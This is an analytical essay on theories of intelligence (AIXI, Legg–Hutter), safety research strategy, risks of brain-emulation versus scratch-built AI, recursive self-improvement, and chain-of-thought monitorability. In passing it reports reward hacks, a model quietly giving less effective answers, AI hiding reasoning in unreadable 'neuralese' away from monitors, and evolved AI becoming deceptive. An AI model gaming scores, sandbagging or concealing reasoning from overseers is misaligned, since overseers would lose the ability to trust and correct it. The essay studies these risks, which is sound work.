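The theory treats every task as a repeated exchange in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one, but they might be biased. AIXI would start with every computable hypothesis about the game, giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each toss it would update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. It would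 then work through all possible futures and choose the guess with the highest expected total reward.

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same ideas to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a single number for any agent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain why such a number would be valuable: without a precise definition of intelligence, AI has no reliable way to measure its progress. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

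Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and the definition admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is preferable.

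Suppose the only two environments were a simple guessing game, which takes 2 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 6. The guessing game has a weight of 1/4 and chess has a weight of 1/64. A chess specialist has an expected reward of 0.1 in the guessing game and 1.0 in chess. A general learner has an expected reward of 0.8 in the guessing game and 0.2 in chess.

Specialist: (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/64 × 1.0) ≈ 0.041

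General learner: (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/64 × 0.2) ≈ 0.203

The learner scores five times as high as the specialist, though the specialist would have won by 1.1 to 1.0 if both environments had counted equally. *Universal Intelligence* likewise ranks Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. In reality, describing chess takes far more than 6 bits, so mastering it would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

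Nobody can compute this measure for a real agent, and faster computers will not help. Computing K requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment. Finding a 50-bit program that does so proves only that K is at most 50. A 40-bit program that is still running might eventually produce the same description, and no general method can tell whether an unfinished program will ever stop. AIXI has the same problem because it uses the same weights. Even if the weights were known, AIXI would have too many futures to examine. If an agent has two possible actions at each step and the environment has two possible responses, there are more than a billion billion possible histories after thirty steps.

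### A score that depends on the computer

A more serious difficulty for using the measure as a guide is that a program's length depends on its language, or more exactly on the choice of reference computer. This is harmless for many purposes, because a short translation program lets one computer run another's programs, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. But a few bits of length can change a weight greatly. If a different reference computer described chess in 2 bits and the guessing game in 6, the specialist would score 0.252 and the learner 0.063, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

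Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such cases can be arbitrarily bad. In one example, they take any rule of conduct, such as always turning left, and choose a reference computer that gives high initial probability to a world that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule, then never rewards it again. AIXI keeps turning left as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so. It never discovers that the punishment is imaginary, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

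Depending on the choice of reference computer, AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum on the measure it was supposed to maximise, and almost any computable behaviour can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on this choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help with AIXI's failure to learn to act optimally, but the choice of reference computer still affects the intelligence score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

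So the formula does not settle the disagreement about definitions of AGI, because somebody still has to decide which tasks matter most. Here, that decision is implicit in the choice of a computer.

### What the theory has contributed to practice

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first version of the theory that an ordinary computer could run. It sampled possible futures instead of searching through all of them, and it considered a much smaller class of hypotheses. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes test games that include poker with a three-card deck and a version of Pacman in which the agent cannot observe the whole game. These results were encouraging for a single general method, but they were a long way from translation or programming.

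In 2026 Genewein and colleagues wrote that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and that practical algorithms derived from it that also scale remain elusive. Hutter and Legg are coauthors, so this assessment can't be attributed to hostility toward the theory. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

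They also think the theory helps explain why the current approach works. The regularities that help a model predict text would also let it compress that text, so pretraining on an enormous range of text can count as a rough but feasible approximation to AIXI's method of prediction. Run-time reasoning and agent software would supply some of the planning that AIXI does by examining possible futures. This partly supports the belief that the current approach can go much further, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

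However, the explanation came after the success. OpenAI did not need AIXI to decide to train GPT-3, and explaining in hindsight why a method works is an easier test of a theory than using the theory to choose the method in advance. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect that people may build superintelligence before anyone has unified its theoretical foundations.

### The bitter lesson and overtheorising

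Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computing power. He uses this to explain why so much careful design has failed. Researchers tend to design for the computers they have. Building in human knowledge improves results on those computers and is personally satisfying. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, computers become far more powerful, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning performs better.

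Sutton gives four main examples. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and simple geometric shapes.

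AIXI is a general theory that fits Sutton's lesson fairly well, because he recommends building in only the general methods of search and learning, and AIXI consists of little else. The lesson is a stronger objection to Soar, which has rules and a structure borrowed from humans, and to any plan to design sixty parts by hand.

Genewein and colleagues think Sutton's conclusion needs a qualification. Giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic problem, even chess. The breakthroughs came from more efficient search, such as programs that learn to estimate how good a position is and so avoid following every line of play. People had to invent those methods, so a small team still has plenty of work to do. If the ten researchers decide by hand which kinds of lesson an agent should remember, a much larger model will probably make their categories obsolete before the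 grant ends. Training the agent to decide what is worth remembering should instead give them a method that improves with more computing power.

Researchers can overtheorise even when they aren't trying to imitate the mind. In the 1980s many gifted people treated computer vision as applied mathematics and studied the geometry of images in depth. Some of that work was valuable, but it did not enable computers to recognise everyday objects reliably. Large collections of photographs and more powerful computers eventually did. Differential geometry is the wrong starting point for someone who wants a robot to deliver the mail. In deep learning especially, useful techniques have often come from tinkering, and researchers still disagree about why the resulting networks perform so well on new data.

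The history of the steam engine supports both sides. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, so the engineers had been right not to wait. But Carnot showed that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency that depends on the temperatures it works between. Engineers could not build an engine from that result alone, but they could use it to rule out impossible improvements.

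### Whether safety needs theory first

Steam engineers could learn from failure, although boilers sometimes exploded and killed people. Capability researchers can usually do the same, trying another method when one fails. This is the main reason that practice is so far ahead of theory. But it is a much weaker reason to neglect theory in safety research, because a sufficiently powerful AI system might fail in a way that leaves nobody able to try again.

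The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, bases its research programme on this difference. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. RESI accepts that testing is crucial for finding failures but points out that no number of tests can show that an important class of failures is absent. It wants designers to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before release.

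Starting from a general theory follows the model of cryptography. People once designed ciphers by ingenuity and patched them when others broke them. The field changed when researchers defined security exactly. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can correctly guess, noticeably more than half the time, which message was encrypted. Cryptographers could then prove that certain schemes met the definition, assuming some mathematical problem was as hard as they believed. The definition covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do.

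AI safety has a few guarantees of a similar kind. When an AI system produces a computer-checked proof, a mathematician can rely on it without trusting the system, however clever the system is, because a small and well-understood program has verified every step. But the checker confirms only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. It would not help us judge whether an AI system's business plan is honest, because nobody has defined honesty in a form that a program can check.

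Cryptography may be an unusually favourable case. The attack on a cipher is easy to state, and cryptographers design every part of the scheme they want to prove secure. In AI, by contrast, people disagree about what a safe system would do, and no one designs the billions of parameters in a trained network. Some researchers hope to choose a design with safer aims from the beginning, such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. RESI's suggested directions include ways to verify work that people delegate to AI. That work may be easier to guarantee than anything about the network's inner workings.

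A theory built before the systems exist may also describe the wrong ones. Machine learning goes through sudden changes that make whole families of methods obsolete, as happened in vision after 2012 and in language processing a few years later. A safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still applied to language models. That researcher could have done more lasting good by training students or collecting useful data, because students' skills and data are more likely than algorithms to remain useful when methods change.

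AIXI shows how mixed the record of early theory can be. It describes an agent that only maximises reward. This was a poor description of a text predictor like GPT-3, but it fits newer models somewhat better because developers now use so much of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Theorists are also trying to widen AIXI's scope. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to goals other than reward and describes the extension as potentially important for alignment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the original AIXI's inability to represent itself as part of the world it acts in, which arises because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Real AI systems run on computers that they could in principle tamper with, so a theory of their safety needs to account for this.

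RESI responds to the worry about unknown systems by suggesting that researchers study constraints that every system has to satisfy. Modern cryptographers worked out what any cipher could and could not achieve, in addition to examining the ciphers of their day. This is a good answer when such constraints exist, because an impossibility result for every learning system would also hold for systems that nobody has imagined. But a more general result may reveal less about any particular system, as the Legg–Hutter measure illustrates.

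RESI says its approach has to be fast enough, but that is no evidence that it will be. Its better reasons are that partial results can help along the way and that AI can speed up the research. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, so a shortage of people who can write proofs may no longer hold such a programme back. They are probably less help in choosing the definitions, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a definition of safety captures what people should care about.

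### What to ask of a theory, and by when

A team thinking of waiting for a theory should first ask which of its decisions the theory might change. The Legg–Hutter measure would not help the ten researchers choose between memory, readable reasoning and neuroscience, because they could not calculate its value for any of the three. But a proof that models can always hide certain kinds of reasoning from anyone who reads their written steps would change the readability project immediately, because the team could stop trying to detect such reasoning and look for other safeguards.

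The theory also needs assumptions that someone can check in a real system. A theorem about an agent with a particular prior has little practical use if nobody can tell whether a trained model has that prior. A modest guarantee about the software around a model may be more useful, because engineers can read that software and control what it lets the model do.

The deadline depends on the kind of result. A guarantee that covers only today's models would have to arrive within months to be of much use, because the leading developers will soon replace those models. A result like the proof checker's, which holds however capable the model is, could take several years and still be valuable. In either case, supporters of the theory should be able to name something useful they expect to finish sooner, such as a definition that sorts known cases correctly or a working demonstration in a small system.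 Without an interim result, a team can't tell whether the theory is nearly ready or will never be ready.

The researchers can develop some of the theory within the readability project. They might define a model's reasoning as readable if a person who sees only the written steps can usually predict the answer, and if changing an important step changes the answer accordingly. They could spend the first three months testing this definition on models trained to give misleading explanations. If those explanations met the definition, the team would learn something about what readability requires and still have 21 months for experiments.

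Hurrying the memory method into use makes less sense, because an agent that keeps learning after release may behave differently from the one that passed the safety tests. The team can experiment in a closed setting without a full theory of how such agents change. But before releasing the method to the public, the team would need at least a tested limit on what the agent can learn, or a reliable way to undo a bad lesson.

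## Comparing whole routes to human-level AI by their risks

The memory method would extend today's language-model agents, while the neuroscience project would help people build AI that works more like a brain. These are different routes to human-level AI, and some routes are probably more dangerous than others. A project could therefore meet all its goals and still bring a more dangerous kind of AI closer.

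A route to human-level AI can be dangerous because people may not understand the AI it produces, because the AI's aims may come from a process that nobody controlled, or because the AI may arrive so suddenly that there is little time to correct mistakes. A route's chance of reaching human-level AI first also matters, because the first such AI will probably strongly influence what comes after it.

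### Emulation, brain-inspired AI and AI from scratch

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how this might work. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between neurons. Researchers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very powerful computer. A good enough copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality. Bostrom thought emulation would need very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The Foresight Institute still calls it a theoretical construct.

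Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, would borrow only some of the brain's principles. Programmers would learn roughly how the brain performs a task and write software that works similarly, without worrying about the biological details. AI from scratch would use algorithms that people devised without copying the brain.

Clune calls detailed copying of the brain the "mimic path" and thinks it is unlikely to be the fastest route to human-level AI. Even if a small artificial network could do the job of a column of cortex, someone committed to mimicry would still simulate the column, which would take much more computation.

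### Why Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI last

Bostrom preferred AI built from scratch to brain-inspired AI because programmers would have to understand what they were making. He compared this to an exam, where a student who works out the answers will usually understand more than one who copies them from a classmate. Programmers who copied the brain's methods might end up with a machine that worked for reasons they couldn't explain. Bostrom had the same objection to brute force, such as using enormous computing power to evolve programs by trial and error.

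Emulation would involve even more copying, but an accurate copy of a kind person would presumably be kind. Brain-inspired AI might be too unlike a person to inherit human aims and too messy for designers to give it the aims they wanted.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) draws this argument as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a human brain, its expected safety first falls because the design gets messier. Safety rises again once the resemblance is close enough for the AI to inherit human values, and it ends higher than it began. The curve isn't based on measurements, so the location of its lowest point is a guess.

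The high end of the curve is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists several objections. An emulation might be accurate enough to do paid work before it was accurate enough to preserve someone's values. Its behavior would be much harder to predict after someone modified it. Human nature may also not be a very good template, since humans are often not very nice.

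*Biological superintelligence* is more favourable to brain-like AI and counts even coarse brain simulations as a possible solution to AI safety. The disagreement is about whether a rough copy of the brain's architecture would have decent motives. Con artists have complete human brains, so a general resemblance to the brain seems a weak guarantee. A designer would have to copy the particular parts that make people care about one another, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

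*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* credits Bostrom with the general point that the order in which emulation's technologies mature affects how much warning people get. If computing power came last, people would probably see emulations of small animals first and get some warning. If a good model of neurons came last, the scans and computers might already be available, so emulation could arrive more suddenly.

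### How work on emulation could produce brain-inspired AI

Suppose a funder decides that emulation is the safest route and pays for better brain scanning. Researchers would also discover from the scans how the brain learns and plans, and a company could use those discoveries in brain-inspired AI long before anyone completed an emulation. This is an example of technology coupling, in which work on one technology also brings another closer.

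Bostrom expected emulation research to run into this problem. Before the technology could preserve a whole personality, it would probably allow a cruder emulation with a distorted, vaguely human mind. Even earlier, the research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", which is the most dangerous route, although the funder had chosen emulation as the safest.

Some invented numbers show how much coupling can matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI from scratch comes first, 40% if brain-inspired AI does, and 10% if emulation does. The table compares a world without an emulation programme to two worlds with one, each based on a different guess about what the programme would do.

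| Route | Risk if first | Chance of being first, no programme | Chance with programme, no coupling | Chance with programme, strong coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Brain-inspired | 40% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Emulation | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| **Overall risk** | | **23%** | **22%** | **25.5%** |

The overall risk is the sum, over the three routes, of each route's risk times its chance of coming first. The programme lowers this risk by one percentage point without coupling but raises it by two and a half points with strong coupling, even though it still makes emulation more likely to come first.

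Moving one percentage point of probability from AI from scratch to emulation lowers the overall risk by 0.1 points, while moving one to brain-inspired AI raises it by 0.2 points. On these numbers, the programme is worthwhile only if it adds more than two points to emulation's chance for every point it adds to brain-inspired AI's. Somebody who thought brain-inspired AI only slightly riskier than AI from scratch would accept a much larger increase in brain-inspired AI's chance for each point added to emulation's.

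### The second transition

The table's 10% risk for emulation may be too low. Emulations would keep some of the limits of the human brain, so AI from scratch would probably overtake them eventually. According to Eth, Bostrom leaned towards AI from scratch mainly because humanity would have to survive that dangerous transition anyway. If emulation came first, humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one.

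Suppose the arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk and the later arrival of AI from scratch still carries the full 20%. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, so the total risk is 24%, which is higher than the 20% risk of going straight to AI from scratch. Developing emulation first is safer only if it cuts the later risk to below about 16%. For the total risk to be 10%, as in the table, the later risk must fall to about 5%.

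Eth thinks emulations could make the second transition much safer. They might think a thousand times faster than biological people, an estimate Eth takes from the economist Robin Hanson, so they could do far more alignment work before anyone built the more powerful AI. They could also supply much more of the human feedback from which an AI might learn human values. If society chose carefully whom to copy, the emulations would also be unusually ethical.

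The first transition looks relatively safe to Eth too. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, and none of them has taken it over. Psychologists and psychiatrists have some experience detecting antisocial tendencies, which they could use to screen emulations. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. Because the brain's architecture is messy, an emulation would struggle to improve itself quickly, giving people time to intervene.

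Eth acknowledges that this could go wrong. In the world that Hanson describes, emulations become cheaper to hire than people, and employers copy whichever ones are most profitable, so market pressure would matter more than anyone's wish to copy exceptionally ethical people. Hanson expects such workers to be careful and law-abiding, which would help, but fiercer competition might also lead companies to treat safeguards as optional. The speed of emulations could also accelerate dangerous research along with safety research.

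### The research steps Eth recommends

Eth supports work on emulation only if it raises the chance that emulation comes first and lowers the chance that AI from scratch does, without raising the chance of brain-inspired AI. This is stricter than the arithmetic in the table, which allows the chance of brain-inspired AI to rise a little as long as the chance of emulation rises more than twice as much. The strictness seems sensible, since nobody knows the actual numbers.

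Eth thinks the development of nanoscale neural probes might meet the condition. These tiny devices would record many kinds of signal inside a living brain, and Eth argues that emulation will probably be impossible without them. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the junctions between them. Slicing up a dead brain reveals its structure but not its activity, and MRI scans work on living brains but are far too coarse. Brain-inspired AI needs general principles more than details, so probes would help it less.

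Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation could do without such technology by combining automated scans of preserved brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. If they were right, the case for probes is weaker because they are a less distinctive contribution to emulation.

Probes would also give brain-inspired AI an advantage over AI from scratch, which seems to violate the condition. Eth replies with an argument about timing. Brain-inspired AI and emulation both depend on neuroscience, so they might arrive close together, say in 2060 and 2062, while AI from scratch might come at any time from 2030 to 2090. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2056, a year before brain-inspired AI. The three-year gain for brain-inspired AI would matter only if AI from scratch was due between 2057 and 2060. This reply depends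 on the two brain-based routes finishing close together, and Eth gives no evidence for that beyond their similarity.

Eth also recommends that alignment research keep pace with AI research, and that people try to speed up safeguards before trying to slow down dangerous technologies. Fewer people work on safeguards, so one more person makes a larger difference. Attempts to slow a technology down face opposition from powerful interests and can provoke a backlash. If only the cautious groups stop, the careless ones will do the remaining work.

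The effect of faster computers on risk is harder to judge. They might help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, because emulation has to simulate so much detail. But they would also make brute-force methods easier to run and let many copies of the first human-level AI run at once.

### How language models changed the comparison

Language models are AI from scratch in the sense that nobody makes them by scanning a brain, but their developers lack the understanding that made Bostrom prefer that route. They design a training process without working out from first principles what the finished network will do. Bostrom objected to brute force because it replaces understanding with enormous computing power, and language model development partly does the same.

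Language models also resemble the brain more than the label "artificial" suggests. In 2014 Bostrom listed some already known principles of the brain, including that it is a neural network and learns through reinforcement. Today's leading models fit both descriptions. Much of the old argument against brain-inspired AI therefore applies to the route the field took, and a funder can no longer avoid that argument by choosing the "artificial" option.

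The source of an AI's aims has also changed, in some ways for the better. Eth asked how anyone could specify a value such as fairness for a machine built from scratch. A language model can already discuss fairness sensibly because it has learned from a large amount of human writing. Developers still have to make it act on such values, and reinforcement learning may instead train it to pursue high scores.

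The likely order of arrival has changed most. Genewein and colleagues say the probable architecture of human-level AI is now "more concrete than ever", though still uncertain. They add that even superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains. Emulation has had no comparable recent success, so it now seems more likely to follow human-level AI than to precede it.

Suppose a funder instead faced invented odds of 95% that language models would be first, 4% for brain-inspired AI and 1% for emulation, with the same risks as before. Funding a programme that doubled emulation's chance at the expense of language models would lower the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points. Funding a safety method that cut the risk from language models from 20% to 19% would lower it by more than nine times as much.

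The result is different for the neuroscience proposal than for an emulation programme. Knowing how social motives work gives general principles that help brain-inspired AI, so the proposal is strongly coupled to that route. But this knowledge could also make brain-inspired AI safer if researchers gained it before they understood how brains learn, and it might suggest better ways to train language models. The 40% risk in the table is based on the assumption that designers lack this knowledge.

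### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

An AI-generating algorithm is a program that would produce general AI by itself, with people choosing only the starting conditions. Clune proposed it in 2019 as the alternative to building an intelligent machine by hand. The idea comes from evolution, a very simple process that began with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind. Evolution is the only process we know can create general intelligence, although it used an enormous amount of computation.

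One of the three "pillars" of Clune's plan is a search for better network architectures. A program, rather than an engineer, decides how to connect the parts of a network by trying many arrangements and keeping those that learn well. By 2019, such searches had found architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, a popular test of image recognition.

Another pillar is learning how to learn. An outer program trains a network on many tasks and rewards it for getting better at learning new ones. Clune and colleagues used this approach on catastrophic forgetting, the problem facing the team with the memory proposal. In their method, some neurons learn to switch learning on in one part of the network and off in the rest, so that a new skill does not overwrite an old one. The approach eventually handled 600 tasks in sequence.

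The remaining pillar, which Clune considers the hardest and least explored, is to generate the learning environments automatically. An early example is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a program that makes obstacle courses for simulated robots. It starts by training a robot on an easy course. Once the robot does well, POET copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap or a steeper hill, and keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for its current robots. The best existing robot then starts training there. Robots often got stuck on their own course until a robot trained on another course was moved there and did much better, as Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments would suggest.

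POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it would never have produced a robot that played chess. Clune wanted environments with no such limit and had begun to use neural networks to generate them. In one experiment, one network learned to generate training images for a second network that had to recognise handwritten digits. People would not have recognised the images as digits, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones.

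Clune thought this route was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. It could use whatever computing power became available, and a small team could start on it immediately.

### Clune's reasons for thinking the route more dangerous

Clune's first worry was that human-level AI could arrive suddenly. Several ingredients might do very little separately but start an open-ended process once a researcher combined them with enough computing power. The researcher might not realise which experiment had the right ingredients until it had worked. Clune considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but did not rule out a jump that surprised everyone.

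A second worry is that imitating evolution could produce AI with dangerous aims. If a researcher made simulated creatures compete to survive, the winners might be violent or deceptive because those traits had helped them win. This could happen without anyone intending it, since researchers are routinely surprised by the strategies that AI systems find for getting a high score. Harsh competition might also be the fastest way to get results, which would give some organisations a reason to use it despite the danger.

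The third risk is opacity. An AI-generating algorithm would probably produce one enormous black box, whereas people would understand more of a machine they had built by hand. Clune concedes that this difference may not matter much, because hand-designed networks are already very hard to understand and will become harder as they grow. The rise of language models has strengthened his point, and opacity is now a problem for nearly every route that is making fast progress.

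Clune also raises a moral concern separate from human safety. Evolution caused animals immense suffering on the way to human intelligence, and Clune asks whether it would be right to repeat this in simulated creatures that might be able to feel. Clune published the proposal anyway, partly because society seemed likely to pursue the fastest route regardless of warnings.

### From evolved robots to AI that does AI research

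Language models gave this route a much better starting point. A search can now begin with a system that already writes code and has learned from published machine learning research, rather than with random networks that leave it to rediscover almost everything. The result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others mean a process in which AI does everything without people. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used "larval version" for an early form in which AI was not yet updating its own code autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the broad definition, but it had not happened by the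 narrow one when Fortune published its explainer in September 2026.

Clune helped bring the idea closer to practice. In 2025, Clune and a team from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrote its own code to score higher on a benchmark. Clune also worked on The AI Scientist, a system designed to automate a whole research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes how the system generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote them up and reviewed its own papers. One manuscript passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this shows only that the system could produce an acceptable paper, not an important one.

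Clune then co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) with Richard Socher, Tim Rocktäschel and others. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that the company launched publicly in May 2026 with over $650 million in funding and fewer than thirty staff. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said that AI which improves itself through open-ended algorithms would be "the fastest path to superintelligence". Its argument is close to the one Clune made in 2019, but the company also has investors and a deadline. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar plan, in which new models power an AI Scientist that then builds better models.

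### What the systems had done by late 2026

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported the company's first results in June. Recursive's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Recursive tried the system on three tasks and beat the previous best result on each.

Recursive's system made its most impressive gain in training a small language model for five minutes on a single chip. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had already worked on this task together. The system found a training recipe that was roughly 1.3 times as fast as theirs at reaching a given quality. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, it cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or about 3%. It also improved 235 pieces of low-level code for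 graphics chips, closing 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated best possible speed.

Progress on such tasks had been quick. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known NanoGPT improvements even with detailed hints. In April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four NanoGPT records that credited an AI agent alongside a person. It called the agents' contributions "relatively shallow", but two months later Recursive's system held the record.

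However, these tasks are unusually well suited to automation. Recursive chose them because each has a clear score and quick feedback, and a five-minute experiment is easy to repeat thousands of times. Also, a method that helps a tiny model may not help a large one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 automated runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun, and the company says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale up. Recursive also acknowledges that some of the techniques its system used may have been in its underlying models' training data.

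The large companies have used AI to help develop their real models. Fortune reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month. These reports are better evidence than the speedruns that the route matters in practice, but the share of tasks AI leads does not translate directly into faster progress, because the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace.

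### The argument over self-improvement

Socher argues for this route on the grounds that "AI is code, and AI can code" (quoted in Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). He reasons that if AI can do research on itself, it can eventually do research on everything else, and he expects all of science to benefit.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that this was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries that because AI works much faster than people, the process will accelerate as AI takes over more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was less alarmed. He pointed out that researchers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

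The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was more dismissive. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Fable 5 model would quietly give less effective answers to some requests, citing recursive self-improvement as a reason. Willison wrote that this justification felt "pretty science-fiction". Researchers were furious, and Anthropic abandoned the policy.

Aguirre and Thickstun disagree mostly about whether the gains will speed up further gains. Suppose AI first takes twelve months to double the speed of AI research. If the faster research then halves the time to the next doubling, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fit within two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. If each doubling also makes the next one twice as hard, every doubling takes twelve months and progress is only exponential. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any real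 process long before growth becomes infinite, but say that nobody knows when those frictions will begin to matter. Thickstun's history of minor gains is weak evidence on this question, because even a process that later accelerates would look unremarkable during its first doubling.

Clune's three worries carry over to this newer route, though not equally. The route starts from language models that people already test and use, so a general intelligence is less likely to emerge overnight from an obscure experiment. A sudden advance would instead come from research accelerating, which people could watch for by measuring how much of the research AI does and how much faster it goes. Recursive's report gives a small example of the worry about aims. To compare results fairly, Recursive first had to remove minor "reward hacks" from the best solution found by the community of people and agents. These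 are tricks that raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. They are a nuisance in a five-minute contest, but a system that designed its successor might build them into the successor's aims.

As for opacity, people can still read the code such a system writes, and Recursive has published some of it. But its best recipe combined changes to the architecture, memory, attention, optimiser, compiler settings and more, so understanding any one of them would not explain the whole improvement. If later systems make such changes faster than people can study them, the published code will not help much.

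This route is also tied to a lot of ordinary work. An agent that could retain what it learned from bookkeeping could probably also retain what it learned from running training experiments, so the memory method would help an automated AI researcher even if the team had designed it for offices. The readability method would also make such a researcher more useful, but it would at least help people see why the researcher had chosen its next experiment.

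## Comparing safer and riskier designs within the current approach

Most AI researchers already work on language models, and few will ever choose between these and brain emulation. Researchers do decide how a model should reason, how much of a job to give to a single network, and how much an AI system may do without approval. *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?*, an online discussion post, suggests that developers should prioritise safer designs that cost little more than the alternatives and are nearly as capable. This matters because few companies will adopt a design that does much less for the same money.

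### Reasoning in text or in internal numbers

A transformer handles text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the network passes a long list of numbers up through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. At the top, the model picks the next token and starts again at the bottom. Later tokens can draw on calculations made for earlier ones, but results from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model writes them down and reads them again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the written reasoning.

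If each layer of a 100-layer network can do one step of a calculation, a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps needs at least ten passes through the network. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. People can usually read these results because the model learned to use words from human text.

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, can work without many of these notes. It passes its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If the imaginary network ran a block of 50 layers twenty times, it could finish all 1,000 steps without writing a word. Researchers call these numbers "neuralese" because the network can use them but people cannot read them.

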